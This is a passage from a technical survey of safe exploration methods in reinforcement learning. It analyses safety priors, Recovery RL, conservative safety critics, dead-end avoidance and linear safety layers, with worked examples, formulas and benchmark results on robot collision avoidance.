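| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
| 0.2 | 1.14 | 0.86 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The prior reduces the rate of unsafe actions exactly when $C > F$, meaning it rejects unsafe actions more often than safe ones. The published formula is correct only when the false alarms equal the misses, so that the prior rejects $U$ actions in total. At $C = 0.2$, such a prior would reject 6 unsafe actions and 24 safe ones, which is worse than rejecting 30 at random and really would make exploration more dangerous.

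The definition of "unsafe" is a larger limitation. Karimpanal and colleagues call an action unsafe if its value under the optimal prior, $Q_P^*$, is below the average for that state. The theorem therefore concerns how well a learned prior agrees with the optimal one, not how often the agent collides with things. If the construction of the prior leaves out a wall, as it can when the value of a source task is close to zero there, hitting that wall does not count as unsafe. If a robot is about to hit something whatever it does, and every action is equally bad, none of its actions count as unsafe. An agent whose prior scores $C = 1$ could therefore still crash often. The theorem also excludes greedy actions, so even a correct ratio does not predict total violations.

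### Fewer collisions in the grid

Karimpanal and colleagues ran their main test in the same grid, with the prior built from its four source tasks. The agent then had 2,000 episodes to learn to reach a fifth goal. Each episode started from a random cell and lasted up to 500 steps. The agent began by exploring on every step and explored less as training went on. They averaged the results over 10 trials.

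They added the prior to ordinary Q-learning and to PRQ-learning, a method that reuses policies from earlier tasks. With either method, the agent collided less often and had a higher return from the start than without the prior. The penalty for a collision is ten times the penalty for an ordinary move, so avoiding collisions raises the return by itself, and the higher return is not separate evidence of better learning. The collision rates, which they plotted separately, are the better evidence for safety.

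The agents with the prior also did better overall than OPS-TL, which chooses among source policies while it learns. Their results were closer to those of PI-SRL, which falls back on a known safe policy. PI-SRL had slightly higher returns at first but barely improved afterwards, whereas the agents with the prior kept learning. Karimpanal and colleagues' agent did not need a safe policy to start from, although it did have four solved tasks.

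Training on the source tasks also causes collisions. If each of the four source agents collided about as often as an agent without the prior does on the fifth task, and the prior prevented 80% of the collisions on each new task, it would take five new tasks to avoid as many collisions as the source tasks had caused. If the source tasks needed solving anyway, every collision avoided later is a gain. Training agents on a real robot only to obtain a prior would make sense only if many new tasks were to follow.

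The grid is the easiest case for the method. Its map stays fixed between tasks, and the agent can compute the mean exactly because there are only four actions.

### Island Navigation

The second environment has a harsher kind of failure. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of small test problems, introduced Island Navigation, in which a robot has to cross an island to a goal without touching the water. Water breaks the robot and ends the episode. The environment also supplies the robot's distance to the nearest water cell, and the robot is meant to keep that distance above zero even while learning.

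Standard algorithms do badly on this. *AI Safety Gridworlds* tested Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, and A2C, an on-policy method. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times, and neither had a way to use the distance signal. The experimenters trained each agent with 20 random seeds (starting points for the random number generator) and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. That makes sense for studying typical learning, but the worst runs matter most in a safety test.

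Karimpanal and colleagues described the robot's state by continuous features, kept the discrete moves, and ran 15 trials. They again report safer exploration with their prior, but they show the result only as curves, without an exact figure for the improvement. Unlike the grid experiment, this one tests whether a neural network can represent $Q_P$ and generalise to states it has not seen, which continuous features require. It does not test action sampling, because a robot with only a few discrete moves does not need it.

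Later work on the same problem suggests that agents need more than a veto on unsafe actions. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* used versions of the island with different starts, goals and water, and trained DQN agents with and without each cell's distance to the water as an input. The agents with this input learned low values for risky cells and high values for safe ones, explored efficiently and found the best policy. Without it, the penalties for falling into the water discouraged exploration, and the agents learned a worse policy. A prior that rejects moves towards the water should lessen this effect by reducing the number of penalties. But it only restricts the agent's actions and doesn't add to what the agent can observe, so the agent must still learn which cells are safe.

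### PointGoal1 with twelve hazards

Only the third experiment used continuous actions. Karimpanal and colleagues took PointGoal1, the Safety Gym task in which the small two-actuator robot drives to a goal, and set the number of hazards to 12. They trained source agents on three tasks with DDPG, built the prior using the 100-action approximation, and ran 1,000 episodes of the target task in each of three trials.

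This setting suits the method better than the grid does in one respect, because the robot senses where hazards are relative to itself, so penalties can carry over to a new layout. The reward suits it less well. The prior can learn only the dangers that the source rewards punish, and the standard reward for this task depends only on the goal, so the source tasks need an added penalty for entering hazards.

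PPO-Lagrangian, which raises a penalty on cost while the agent is over budget, was much safer than the agent with the prior. Unlike that agent, it received the cost signal in the target task and could learn directly from every step spent in a hazard. The agent with the prior had the advantage of experience from three earlier tasks. It was also based on DDPG rather than PPO, so the two methods differ in more than their use of safety information.

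Reducing cost can also reduce performance on the task. In Ray and colleagues' tests on the six constrained tasks with this robot, PPO-Lagrangian incurred 28% of ordinary PPO's cost over the whole of training but ended with only 35% of its return. Those runs lasted 10 million steps. Karimpanal and colleagues' runs were a tenth as long, if their episodes had Safety Gym's usual 1,000 steps.

Still, the result raises doubts about the prior. Ray and colleagues argue that methods without a replay buffer, such as PPO, are fundamentally limited in safety during training because they must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them. An agent that starts with knowledge of the hazards should have its biggest advantage over such a method in a short run. This agent was much less safe, which suggests that the prior was weak, that it faded too early, or that the agent learned too little about the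 hazards after it faded. Running the same agent with a constant bias would help distinguish these explanations.

If the cost signal is available, it makes sense to use it. One could build the prior from Q-functions for cost, or use the prior to make the first episodes safer while PPO-Lagrangian's penalty is still adjusting. Without the signal, PPO-Lagrangian cannot run, but the prior is still useful. For example, a robot might learn its source tasks in a laboratory with cameras that detect every contact, and its target task in a building without them.

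### What three trials can show

Results in reinforcement learning vary a great deal with the random seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) trained one algorithm ten times with identical settings on a simulated running robot and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed so much that a standard test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which would normally be strong evidence that the curves came from different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives a similar example with five seeds per group. The difference between two algorithms was significant on both of the tests used, one with a p-value of 0.031, although the algorithms in fact performed the same.

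Three trials give even weaker evidence. In *CRAX*, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and only slowly after that. They used ten seeds for their own comparisons.

If two methods are equally safe and each has three trials, there is a one in ten chance that all three results from one method will be better than all three from the other. This happens in two of the 20 equally likely ways to divide the six results between the methods. With ten trials each, as in the grid, the chance of such complete separation is about one in 92,000.

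A very large gap between methods is stronger evidence than their ranking alone, because only extreme variation between runs would produce it by chance. PPO-Lagrangian's lead on safety is that large, and it agrees with the large reductions in cost that Ray and colleagues found with the same robot. They also used only three seeds per task, but they found the same pattern across six tasks. Moderate differences in the PointGoal1 experiment deserve much less confidence, and the size of the prior's benefit is too uncertain to base plans on.

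Three trials are also too few to detect rare failures reliably. If one run in five failed badly, there would be a 51% chance of seeing no such failures in three runs, compared with 11% for ten runs and 3.5% for the 15 runs in Island Navigation. The quality of the prior also depends on how the source agents happened to train. If all the trials in an experiment share one set of source Q-functions, they show only how the target agent varies, however many there are. Measuring how often the method produces a bad prior would require retraining the source agents for every trial.

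## Learning risk from recorded failures: Recovery RL and conservative safety critics

Data from a robot's past crashes are useful for its next task, and operators can collect more by deliberately steering it into obstacles. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) trains a safety critic on such data and pairs it with a second policy that takes over when the robot is in danger. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar et al., 2020) addresses the problem that learned critics can rate an action as safe merely because the data contain nothing like it.

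### Two policies and a switch

In Recovery RL, the task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, while the recovery policy minimises estimated risk and ignores the task. The estimate comes from a critic $Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)$, which learns the discounted probability of a future violation from a Bellman equation for failures. At each step, the task policy proposes an action $a^{\text{task}}_t$, and the agent executes

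$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^{\text{task}}_t & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a^{\text{task}}_t) \le \varepsilon \\ a^{\text{rec}}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $\varepsilon$ applies to discounted risk, which depends on how soon a failure would happen as well as how likely it is. In one navigation task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used a risk discount of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.3. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a discounted risk of $0.8^5 = 0.33$, and one that is certain to happen in six steps has 0.26, so the recovery policy takes over about five steps before a certain collision. It would not take over for a 35% chance of a collision on the next step, because the discounted risk is 0.28.

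The recovery policy can be model-free or model-based. The model-free version is a network trained by gradient descent on the critic's predicted risk, much as DDPG trains its actor by gradient ascent on a reward Q-function. The model-based version learns how actions change the state, simulates many action sequences and picks the one with the lowest total predicted risk.

The critic and the recovery policy first train on recorded data that include violations. During the target task, the critic continues to train after every step on a batch of old and new transitions. It estimates risk under the combined behaviour of the two policies, so a state's risk should fall once the recovery policy has learned to escape from it.

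### Which action to store

When the recovery policy takes over, the agent trains the critic on the executed action, because that action led to the next state. To train the task policy, the agent stores the action that the task policy proposed.

Suppose the robot is close to a hazard, the task policy proposes accelerating, and the recovery policy brakes instead. Recovery RL records the proposed action in the task policy's data, so the task policy learns that proposing to accelerate there leaves the robot stationary and without reward. If the data contained the executed action instead, the task policy would learn only about braking and might keep proposing to accelerate. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this relabelling in a block-lifting task, the agent rarely succeeded.

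Relabelling makes the recovery policy part of the environment, so an ordinary algorithm can train the task policy. But this environment changes whenever the critic or the recovery policy changes, so convergence results for a fixed environment do not strictly apply.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) argues that relabelling suits off-policy algorithms but biases on-policy ones such as PPO. It omits the recovery steps from the policy gradient and proves that the result is unbiased if the state alone decides when the recovery policy takes over. Recovery RL's switch also depends on the proposed action, so omitting its recovery steps would discard evidence of which proposals caused a takeover. Relabelling keeps that evidence and should not bias the gradient, provided the current task policy sampled the proposals and the switching rule stays fixed.

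Using an existing recovery controller, Daneshmand and colleagues recorded 21 to 255 times fewer falls than with ordinary PPO on three simulated walking and running robots. Ordinary PPO had no such controller, so the reduction reflects both the controller and the new gradient.

### Seven tests of Recovery RL

The six simulated tasks are two open navigation tasks, a maze, another maze in which the agent sees only images, and two versions of lifting a red block without toppling the blocks around it. In the harder version, the agent must also avoid a moving arm. The physical test used a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to use overhead camera images to bring the tip of its arm within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles.

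To collect data for navigation and for the physical robot, the researchers started the agent in various places and steered it towards the nearest obstacle. For the blocks, they guided the gripper towards the red block and added noise to its movements when it got close. The table's last column gives the share of target-task violations that happened when the recovery policy was already in control. These figures are for the model-based version, except on the physical robot, where only the model-free version ran.

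| Task | Recorded transitions | Transitions with violations | Later violations during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 8,000 | 455 | Few or no violations |
| Navigation 2 | 8,000 | 778 | Few or no violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 86% |
| Maze from images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 58% |
| Block lifting | 20,000 | 363 | 98% |
| Block lifting with moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 27% |
| Physical robot | 6,000 | 649 | 0% |

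The simulated comparison included unconstrained SAC and five safe learning methods, all built on SAC. One subtracts a fixed penalty for violations. The other four use the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL, but use it to change what the task policy optimises. One of these, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), also rejects actions that the critic rates as too risky. Comparing Recovery RL with these four therefore tests how best to use the critic.

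Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by

$$\frac{1 + \text{total successes}}{1 + \text{total violations}}$$

On this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation (ten runs per task) and 3 times better on the physical robot (three runs). On the robot, it was compared only with unconstrained SAC and a method with a Lagrangian penalty. The model-free version did much worse at block lifting than the model-based one, perhaps because planning several steps ahead compensates for errors in the critic.

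The ratio exaggerates small differences when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes scores 101 if it has no violations and 50.5 if it has one. The ratio also leaves out the violations in the recorded data. If that data contained 455 violations and the agent then had 100 successes and four violations, its score would be 20 without the recorded violations and 0.22 with them. Leaving them out doesn't affect the comparison among methods that share the critic, but it matters to anyone who has to collect the data on a real machine.

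Recovery RL still did well on block lifting with 1,000 transitions, far fewer than the researchers originally supplied. Only about 18 of these would include violations if the mix stayed the same. Pretraining was essential, and omitting it hurt performance much more than freezing the critic and the recovery policy during the target task.

The last column of the table suggests that different tasks need different remedies. On the physical robot, the critic did not trigger the recovery policy before any of the violations, so it needed to detect danger better. In ordinary block lifting, the critic nearly always triggered the recovery policy before a violation, but the policy either failed or took over too late.

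### How a search for safety finds the critic's errors

Training corrects a critic only at the states and actions in its data, so its estimates for other actions are extrapolations. If a log contains only gentle, harmless manoeuvres near a hazard, the critic may also predict low risk for full acceleration there.

When the critic extrapolates, it can overestimate or underestimate risk, but an agent that searches for low-risk actions will tend to find the underestimates. Suppose 100 possible actions each have a true risk of 0.30, and the critic's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest estimate will be about 0.05 on average, so the agent will probably find an action that appears safe although none is. Recovery RL's recovery policy performs this kind of search whenever it adjusts its actions to lower the critic's estimate. The Bellman equation then spreads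 the error to earlier states, which look safer if a safe-looking action seems to be available later.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, measured this bias in two established constrained learning algorithms. In several environments, the critics' estimates during training were consistently lower than the average costs over 1,000 episodes. These agents were learning from their own experience as they collected it, so the bias is not limited to learning from old recordings.

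Safety critics also become less accurate when conditions change. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested an ordinary safety critic on robot manipulation, scoring it by the average of its accuracy on safe runs and on unsafe runs, so guessing would score 0.5. In a simulated block task, changes to the appearance and layout of the scene reduced the score from 0.85 to 0.66. On a real robot inserting a USB plug, new objects and cable positions reduced it from 0.70 to 0.58.

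### Raising the estimates for unfamiliar actions

Bharadhwaj and colleagues counter the bias by adding a penalty to the critic's training objective. If $D$ is the stored data, $\pi$ the current policy and $y$ the usual Bellman target, the critic minimises

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \pi}[Q(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big]$$

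The first term raises the estimated risk of actions that the current policy would take, and the second lowers that of recorded actions. The terms cancel where the two distributions agree. The estimate therefore rises for actions that the policy is likely to take but that are rare in the data. The method adapts conservative Q-learning, which uses the opposite signs to keep reward estimates low when an agent learns from recorded data.

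For a critic that stores a separate value for each action, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is the frequency of the action in the data for that state. Suppose the robot braked in 90% of the recordings near some hazard and swerved in 10%, while its current policy would do each half the time. Both actions have a Bellman target of 0.05, but the true risk of swerving is 0.30. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimate for swerving becomes $0.05 + 0.05 \times (5 - 1) = 0.25$, and the estimate for braking falls slightly, to 0.03. A threshold of 0.1, which would have let both actions through, now stops the swerve.

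If the data contained no swerving, nothing would lower the estimate for swerving, and it would rise to the maximum of 1. A neural network shares its parameters among many actions and states, so its estimates match the formula only approximately. Bharadhwaj and colleagues found nearly the same performance with $\alpha$ at 0.05, 0.5 and 5.

Their agent has no recovery policy. It samples up to 100 actions from its own policy, looking for one whose estimated risk is within a threshold, and if none passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimate. The threshold is

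$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)(\chi - \hat{V}_C)$$

where $\chi$ is the acceptable failure probability per episode and $\hat{V}_C$ the recent failure rate. This is very strict. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a limit of 3% and a recent failure rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.0002. In the first round of training it is zero, and it turns negative whenever failures exceed the limit. At those times no action with a positive estimate passes, and the agent simply takes the lowest estimate it can find. It is then searching for the critic's errors in just the way that makes underestimates so harmful.

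### The bound on failures

The policy also learns to avoid risk, through a Lagrangian penalty, and each update may change it only slightly. From this Bharadhwaj and colleagues derive a bound on the new policy's failure probability, which holds with high probability after every update:

$$V_C \le \chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

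Here $\zeta$ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, and $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the risk advantage of the policy's actions. The fraction inside the brackets accounts for the change of policy and depends on the limit $\delta$ on update size and on $\epsilon_C$, the largest average risk advantage of the new policy in any state. The bound assumes that the critic overestimates on average, that each update solves the constrained problem, and that every executed action passes the threshold. The last assumption is false whenever none of the 100 sampled actions passes.

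The experimental settings make the bound very weak. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the fraction inside the brackets is about $14\,\epsilon_C$. To guarantee a failure probability below $\chi$, the overestimate $\Delta$ must exceed that amount, even with no sampling error. The paper's only general limit on $\epsilon_C$ is 2. At that value, the overestimate would have to exceed 28, but no risk estimate can exceed 1. With a more plausible overestimate of 0.1, $\epsilon_C$ would have to stay below 0.007 in every state. The theorem explains why overestimating risk helps, but it does not guarantee that the agents in the experiments keep their failure probability below $\chi$.

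The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. The experiments used five simulated tasks. A point robot and a car each had to avoid traps, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without leaving a marked area in another, and a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. The baselines included unconstrained learning, a fixed penalty for failures, constrained policy optimization, and a set of 20 critics whose disagreement indicated uncertainty. Over four runs per task, the conservative critic reduced the failure rate by up to 50% relative to earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or better task rewards. Some baselines also reached almost no failures, but later in training.

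These agents started with no recorded failures, so they had to fail in order to learn. Even with $\chi = 0$, they failed quite a few times early on, and the failure rate took about 500 episodes to drop below the limit. In a further test with the car, the researchers supplied 1,000 transitions labelled safe or unsafe. All the methods then failed less often, and the data particularly helped the conservative critic, which acts as a safety prior when used this way.

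### When caution blocks learning

The penalty depends on how familiar an action is, not on how dangerous it is. If swerving in the example had a true risk of 0.05, its estimate would rise to 0.25. The agent would then reject the swerve and never learn that it was safe, so the estimate would stay high as long as the policy kept proposing it. In the experiments, stricter limits led to fewer failures and slower learning. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that a large enough overestimate would make the agent reject every action and stop, so they limit the search to 100 samples.

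Gao and colleagues raise the estimates only near known dangers. Their agent stores unsafe states from its recent experience and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. The extra cost shrinks when the critic's estimates exceed the costs the agent observes. This method does not penalize unfamiliar but harmless actions, but it also gives no protection against a danger unlike any in memory.

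Unnecessary caution can also come from judging a state by the wrong policy. Suppose a learner driver is approaching a wall, with two steps left in which starting to brake would prevent a crash. If the learner has a 50% chance of braking at each step, the risk of a crash is 25%. But if an instructor can take over and always brakes in time, the learner can safely get this close. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, argue that Recovery RL makes this mistake because its critic evaluates an untrained task policy. As described, Recovery RL's critic evaluates the task and recovery policies together, which should reduce the problem but not remove it, since the task policy still acts whenever the estimated risk is below the threshold.

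Zhang and colleagues evaluate only the recovery policy, so their critic should ideally identify dead ends, the states from which every policy leads to failure. Suppose the environment is deterministic and failure always follows within $H$ steps of entering a dead end. Under the best recovery policy, a safe state has a risk of 0 and a dead end has a risk of at least $\gamma^{H-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $H = 10$, this minimum is about 0.39. A threshold of $\gamma^H \approx 0.35$ on an action's risk then blocks every step into a dead end and allows all other steps.

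Learning the best recovery policy from recordings means finding the lowest-risk action in each state, which again favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates. Zhang and colleagues use expectile regression, which estimates roughly the lowest risk among the recorded actions without evaluating any others. *V-OCBF* (2025), a method for learning safety filters from recorded data, also uses expectile regression. Zhang and colleagues' recovery policy may still try an unrecorded action, because that can be better than a recorded one known to fail.

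They compared their method with Recovery RL in Safety Gym, ending each episode at the first violation. The recorded data came from 2 million transitions, a hundred times as many as Recovery RL had for block lifting.

| Task | Return, Recovery RL | Return, dead-end method | Training violations, Recovery RL | Training violations, dead-end method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 408 | 236 |
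| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 1,006 | 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 546 | 706 |

The dead-end method earned far more reward with fewer violations on the point robot and the car, but on the four-legged robot it earned the same reward with more violations. Both methods prevented most of the 12,375 violations that unconstrained SAC had in PointGoal1.

The dead-end method also keeps its critic and recovery policy fixed during the target task, which could explain part of its advantage. A further test removed this difference by attaching each method's pretrained critic and recovery policy to a finished SAC policy. In PointGoal1, Recovery RL took over on 55% of steps and still had violations in about 12% of episodes. The dead-end method took over on 28% of steps and had no violations in 500 episodes.

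### Looking ahead and measuring uncertainty

Newer recovery methods are designed to make the critic's risk estimates more reliable. In *Failure-Aware RL*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) use a learned model to predict the next few states and whether they will contain a violation. They train the model on examples of success and failure, and the recovery policy on demonstrations of escaping from near-failures. They then keep both fixed, because the target task produces too few failures to improve the recovery policy.

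In four simulated pushing and ball-kicking tasks, this model had 12% to 48% fewer failed episodes than Recovery RL's type of critic. The largest gain came with a rolling ball, where failures dropped from 1,687 to 879. In the task with the smallest gain, the difference between the methods was smaller than the variation between runs. On a real robot arm, the full method had 73% fewer failures than the same learner without protection, averaged over three tasks with 50 training episodes each. People spent 30 to 60 minutes per task giving demonstrations.

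Shithil and Liu estimate risk and unfamiliarity separately, whereas the conservative critic combines them into one number. Their critic outputs a probability distribution over the risk, and they use it to calculate the expected risk and the uncertainty due to lack of data. The recovery policy takes over if either exceeds its threshold. The critic's uncertainty in a region fell when they trained it on more examples from that region.

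They let a real robot arm practise inserting a USB plug in three three-hour sessions for each method. Unprotected learning caused an average of 56 unsafe events per session. With the same recovery policy, an ordinary safety critic reduced this to 35 and the new critic to 15. When the new critic used only the expected risk, without uncertainty, there were 32 unsafe events, so nearly all of its advantage came from treating unfamiliar actions as dangerous. Caution did not hold back learning here, as the final success rate was 83%, compared with 68% for the ordinary critic. The gain was proportionally smaller in a simulated task of carrying a nut and fitting it onto a peg, with 310 unsafe events instead of 358. When the researchers changed the objects and cables around the USB socket, the new critic still missed 43% of the unsafe runs.

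## Correcting an action: the linear safety layer and the receding-horizon critic

Recovery RL replaces a risky action with one chosen by a second policy. A less drastic remedy is to change the action just enough to make it safe. For example, a robot turning and accelerating near a hazard may only need to accelerate less. Dalal and colleagues designed a learned version of this remedy in 2018. They call it a safety layer because it is added as the final layer of the policy network.

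### The nearest safe action

The layer keeps a safety signal $\bar{c}(s)$, such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall, below a limit $C$. Before the task begins, a small neural network learns from recorded transitions how the action changes this signal over one step:

$$\bar{c}(s') \approx \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

The network takes the state as input and outputs the sensitivity $g(s)$, which has one number per actuator. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and the recorded signal. The sensitivity can vary with the state in complicated ways, but within a given state the predicted signal depends linearly on the action. The actions the model treats as safe therefore lie on one side of a straight boundary, and it cannot represent two separate groups of safe actions.

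If the policy proposes the action $\mu$, the layer looks for the closest action that the model predicts to be safe:

$$\min_a\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - \mu \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar{c}(s) + g(s)^\top a \le C$$

A proposal that meets the constraint stays as it is. Otherwise the closest safe action lies on the boundary, and the shortest way there runs along $g$, so $a^* = \mu - \lambda g$ for some multiplier $\lambda$. Putting this into $\bar{c} + g^\top a^* = C$ and solving gives

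$$\lambda = \frac{\bar{c}(s) + g^\top \mu - C}{g^\top g}$$

The numerator is the amount by which the proposal would exceed the limit. If it is negative, $\lambda$ is zero.

Suppose the signal is 0.85, the limit is 1.0, the sensitivity is (0.5, −0.2) and the policy proposes (0.6, 0.1). The predicted signal is $0.85 + 0.30 - 0.02 = 1.13$, which is 0.13 above the limit. Dividing this excess by $0.5^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.29$ gives a multiplier of about 0.448. Subtracting the multiplier times the sensitivity from the proposed action gives a corrected action of about (0.376, 0.190), which brings the predicted signal to exactly 1.0. The first actuator changes more than the second because it has more influence on the signal.

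Dalal and colleagues first tried a network that takes the state and the action as inputs, which can represent curved boundaries. It corrected unsafe actions to safe ones, but it needed a gradient search at every step, with carefully chosen step sizes and no guarantee of finding the closest safe action. The linear model computes the correction with only a few multiplications.

### Four tasks without a violation

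In two of the four simulated test tasks, the agent sets the velocity of a ball that must follow a moving target without leaving a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it controls the thrust of a spaceship that must reach a target without touching the walls of a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. For each task, Dalal and colleagues used their 1,000 episodes of random actions to train one network per constraint, each with only ten hidden neurons. They then kept these networks fixed while DDPG learned the task.

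After every training episode, the researchers ran an evaluation episode and noted whether it ended in a violation. With the safety layer, no evaluation episode did in any of the ten runs per task. Without it, DDPG often violated the constraints, even with a penalty for approaching the boundary. They tried six widths for the penalised zone, and a substantial share of episodes still ended in violations at every width.

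The safety layer also helped the agent learn. In both spaceship tasks, the agent earns a reward only at the target, and any violation ends the episode. DDPG did not learn a reasonable policy for either task, with or without the penalty, but it quickly learned good policies for both with the safety layer.

The count of zero excludes violations during pretraining and during the training episodes, in which DDPG adds exploration noise. The layer can remove the dangerous part of this noise only if it is added before the layer corrects the action.

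### Corners, weak actuators and inertia

When there are several constraints, the method calculates a multiplier for each and applies only the largest, because it assumes that at most one constraint needs a correction at a time. Suppose a robot in a corner can safely move 0.1 in each of two directions and proposes (0.5, 0.4). The layer reduces the first number to 0.1 and leaves the second alone, although it is 0.3 too high. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems near corners in their tasks. In other tasks, an engineer could solve for all the constraints together, which takes more computation, or replace them with a single signal, the distance to the nearest wall. The single signal worked about as well in a brief test on the simplest task.

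The formula also ignores actuator limits. If both actuators in the worked example range from −1 to 1, they can lower the signal by at most 0.7 in one step. From a signal of 1.8, even the strongest correction would leave it at 1.1. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, study a related filter that is linear in a transformed version of the state. Before training, they compare the largest change the actuators can make in one step with the margin the filter keeps for model errors. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning. One task failed at 0.91, but another worked at 1.38.

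More accurate models do not solve this problem. When Kushwaha and Biron made a simulated quadrotor 5% heavier, it broke its altitude limit in every episode of two tasks, despite the filter. Replacing the learned model with a far more accurate physical one made no difference, because the extra weight had used up half the available thrust range.

Inertia is the most fundamental difficulty. The linear model predicts that the signal stays the same when the action is zero. This is right for the ball, whose velocity is the action, but a spaceship with its engines off keeps drifting. As long as the signal is within the limit, the model predicts that switching off the engines is safe, so the layer doesn't have to brake the ship until it has crossed the limit. Dalal and colleagues therefore set the limit 0.1 before the real boundary for the ball and 0.05 before it for the spaceship, in a corridor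 1 unit wide.

The margin a vehicle needs depends on its speed. At speed $v$ and with maximum deceleration $b$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. If the spaceship could slow down by 0.1 units per second each second, a margin of 0.05 would be just enough at a speed of 0.1. At twice that speed it would need 0.2, a fifth of the corridor's width on each side. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that some actions have effects far into the future, and restrict their method to systems where a correction over one or a few steps is enough.

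Later tests show how the layer performs when its conditions do not hold. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compares it with other methods on six tasks, using five runs each. All the methods build on TD3, an improved version of DDPG. The table gives the percentage of training steps with a violation.

| Task | TD3 alone | Safety layer | Recovery RL | Lagrangian penalty |
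|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 62.6 | 8.0 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 20.0 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 9.1 |
| Quadrotor following a path | 42.2 | 39.4 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| Safety Gym point robot | 12.8 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube | 12.4 | 12.9 | 6.2 | 10.4 |
| Driving in traffic | 6.2 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 2.3 |

The layer made little difference in three of the tasks. The researchers attribute this to errors in the linear model and to correcting only a single step at a time. But they also gave every method a signal that is 0 until something unsafe happens and then 1, so it doesn't rise as the robot approaches danger and can't be used to set a safety margin. Recovery RL and the Lagrangian method do better because they learn long-term risk from this signal. The test therefore shows that the layer needs a gradual signal, but it doesn't measure how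 well the layer would perform with one.

The benchmark *GUARD* (2023) found that the linear model worked well for a drone and a simple robot arm. On a four-legged robot with more complicated dynamics, the model was less accurate and safety violations rose sharply.

### Accurate predictions, wrong corrections

When Dalal and colleagues kept one random action fixed throughout each recorded episode, instead of drawing a new one at every step, the network predicted the signal better but the safety layer performed worse. They concluded that the variety of actions in the data is what matters.

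A likely reason is that a constant action also shapes the state. A spaceship that has fired the same engine since the start is already drifting in that direction, and the network cannot separate the effect of the drift from that of the current thrust. If it attributes the whole change to the thrust, it predicts that data well but overestimates the engine's power. Suppose the signal is 0.1 above the limit and a unit of thrust really changes it by 0.2. Returning to the limit takes a reverse thrust of 0.5, but if the network estimates the effect as 0.4, the computed correction is only 0.25.

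Kushwaha and Biron measured this problem in a quadrotor. They recorded a trained policy with a little added noise, so only about 3% of the variation in its actions was independent of the state. The resulting model predicted well for actions close to the policy's own, but its estimates of how the four motors affect vertical speed were wrong by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last estimate has the wrong sign, so a filter using it would adjust that motor in the wrong direction.

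They had also set a margin to cover 95% of the model's errors on the recorded policy. On policies that reinforcement learning produced later, the margin covered as little as 3% of the errors. Much stronger noise during recording raised the typical coverage to between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks. Keeping the inaccurate model and recalculating the margin from a new policy's own data worked much less well, because the margin had to grow by a factor of 5 to 13, which for some constraints was more than the actuators could handle.

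This is a problem because Dalal and colleagues want to learn the safety layer from the logs of existing systems, such as data centres, which people or conventional software usually control. Such controllers tend to respond to similar situations in similar ways, so their logs may contain too little independent variation in the actions. Random actions would provide far more informative data but are far more dangerous on a real machine.

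### When many proposals become one action

Corrections also change what the agent can learn. In the worked example, the safety layer corrects the proposals (0.85, 0) and (0.6, 0.1) to the same action because they differ only in the direction of $g$, so both produce the same next state and reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing and study its effect on two ways of training a policy.

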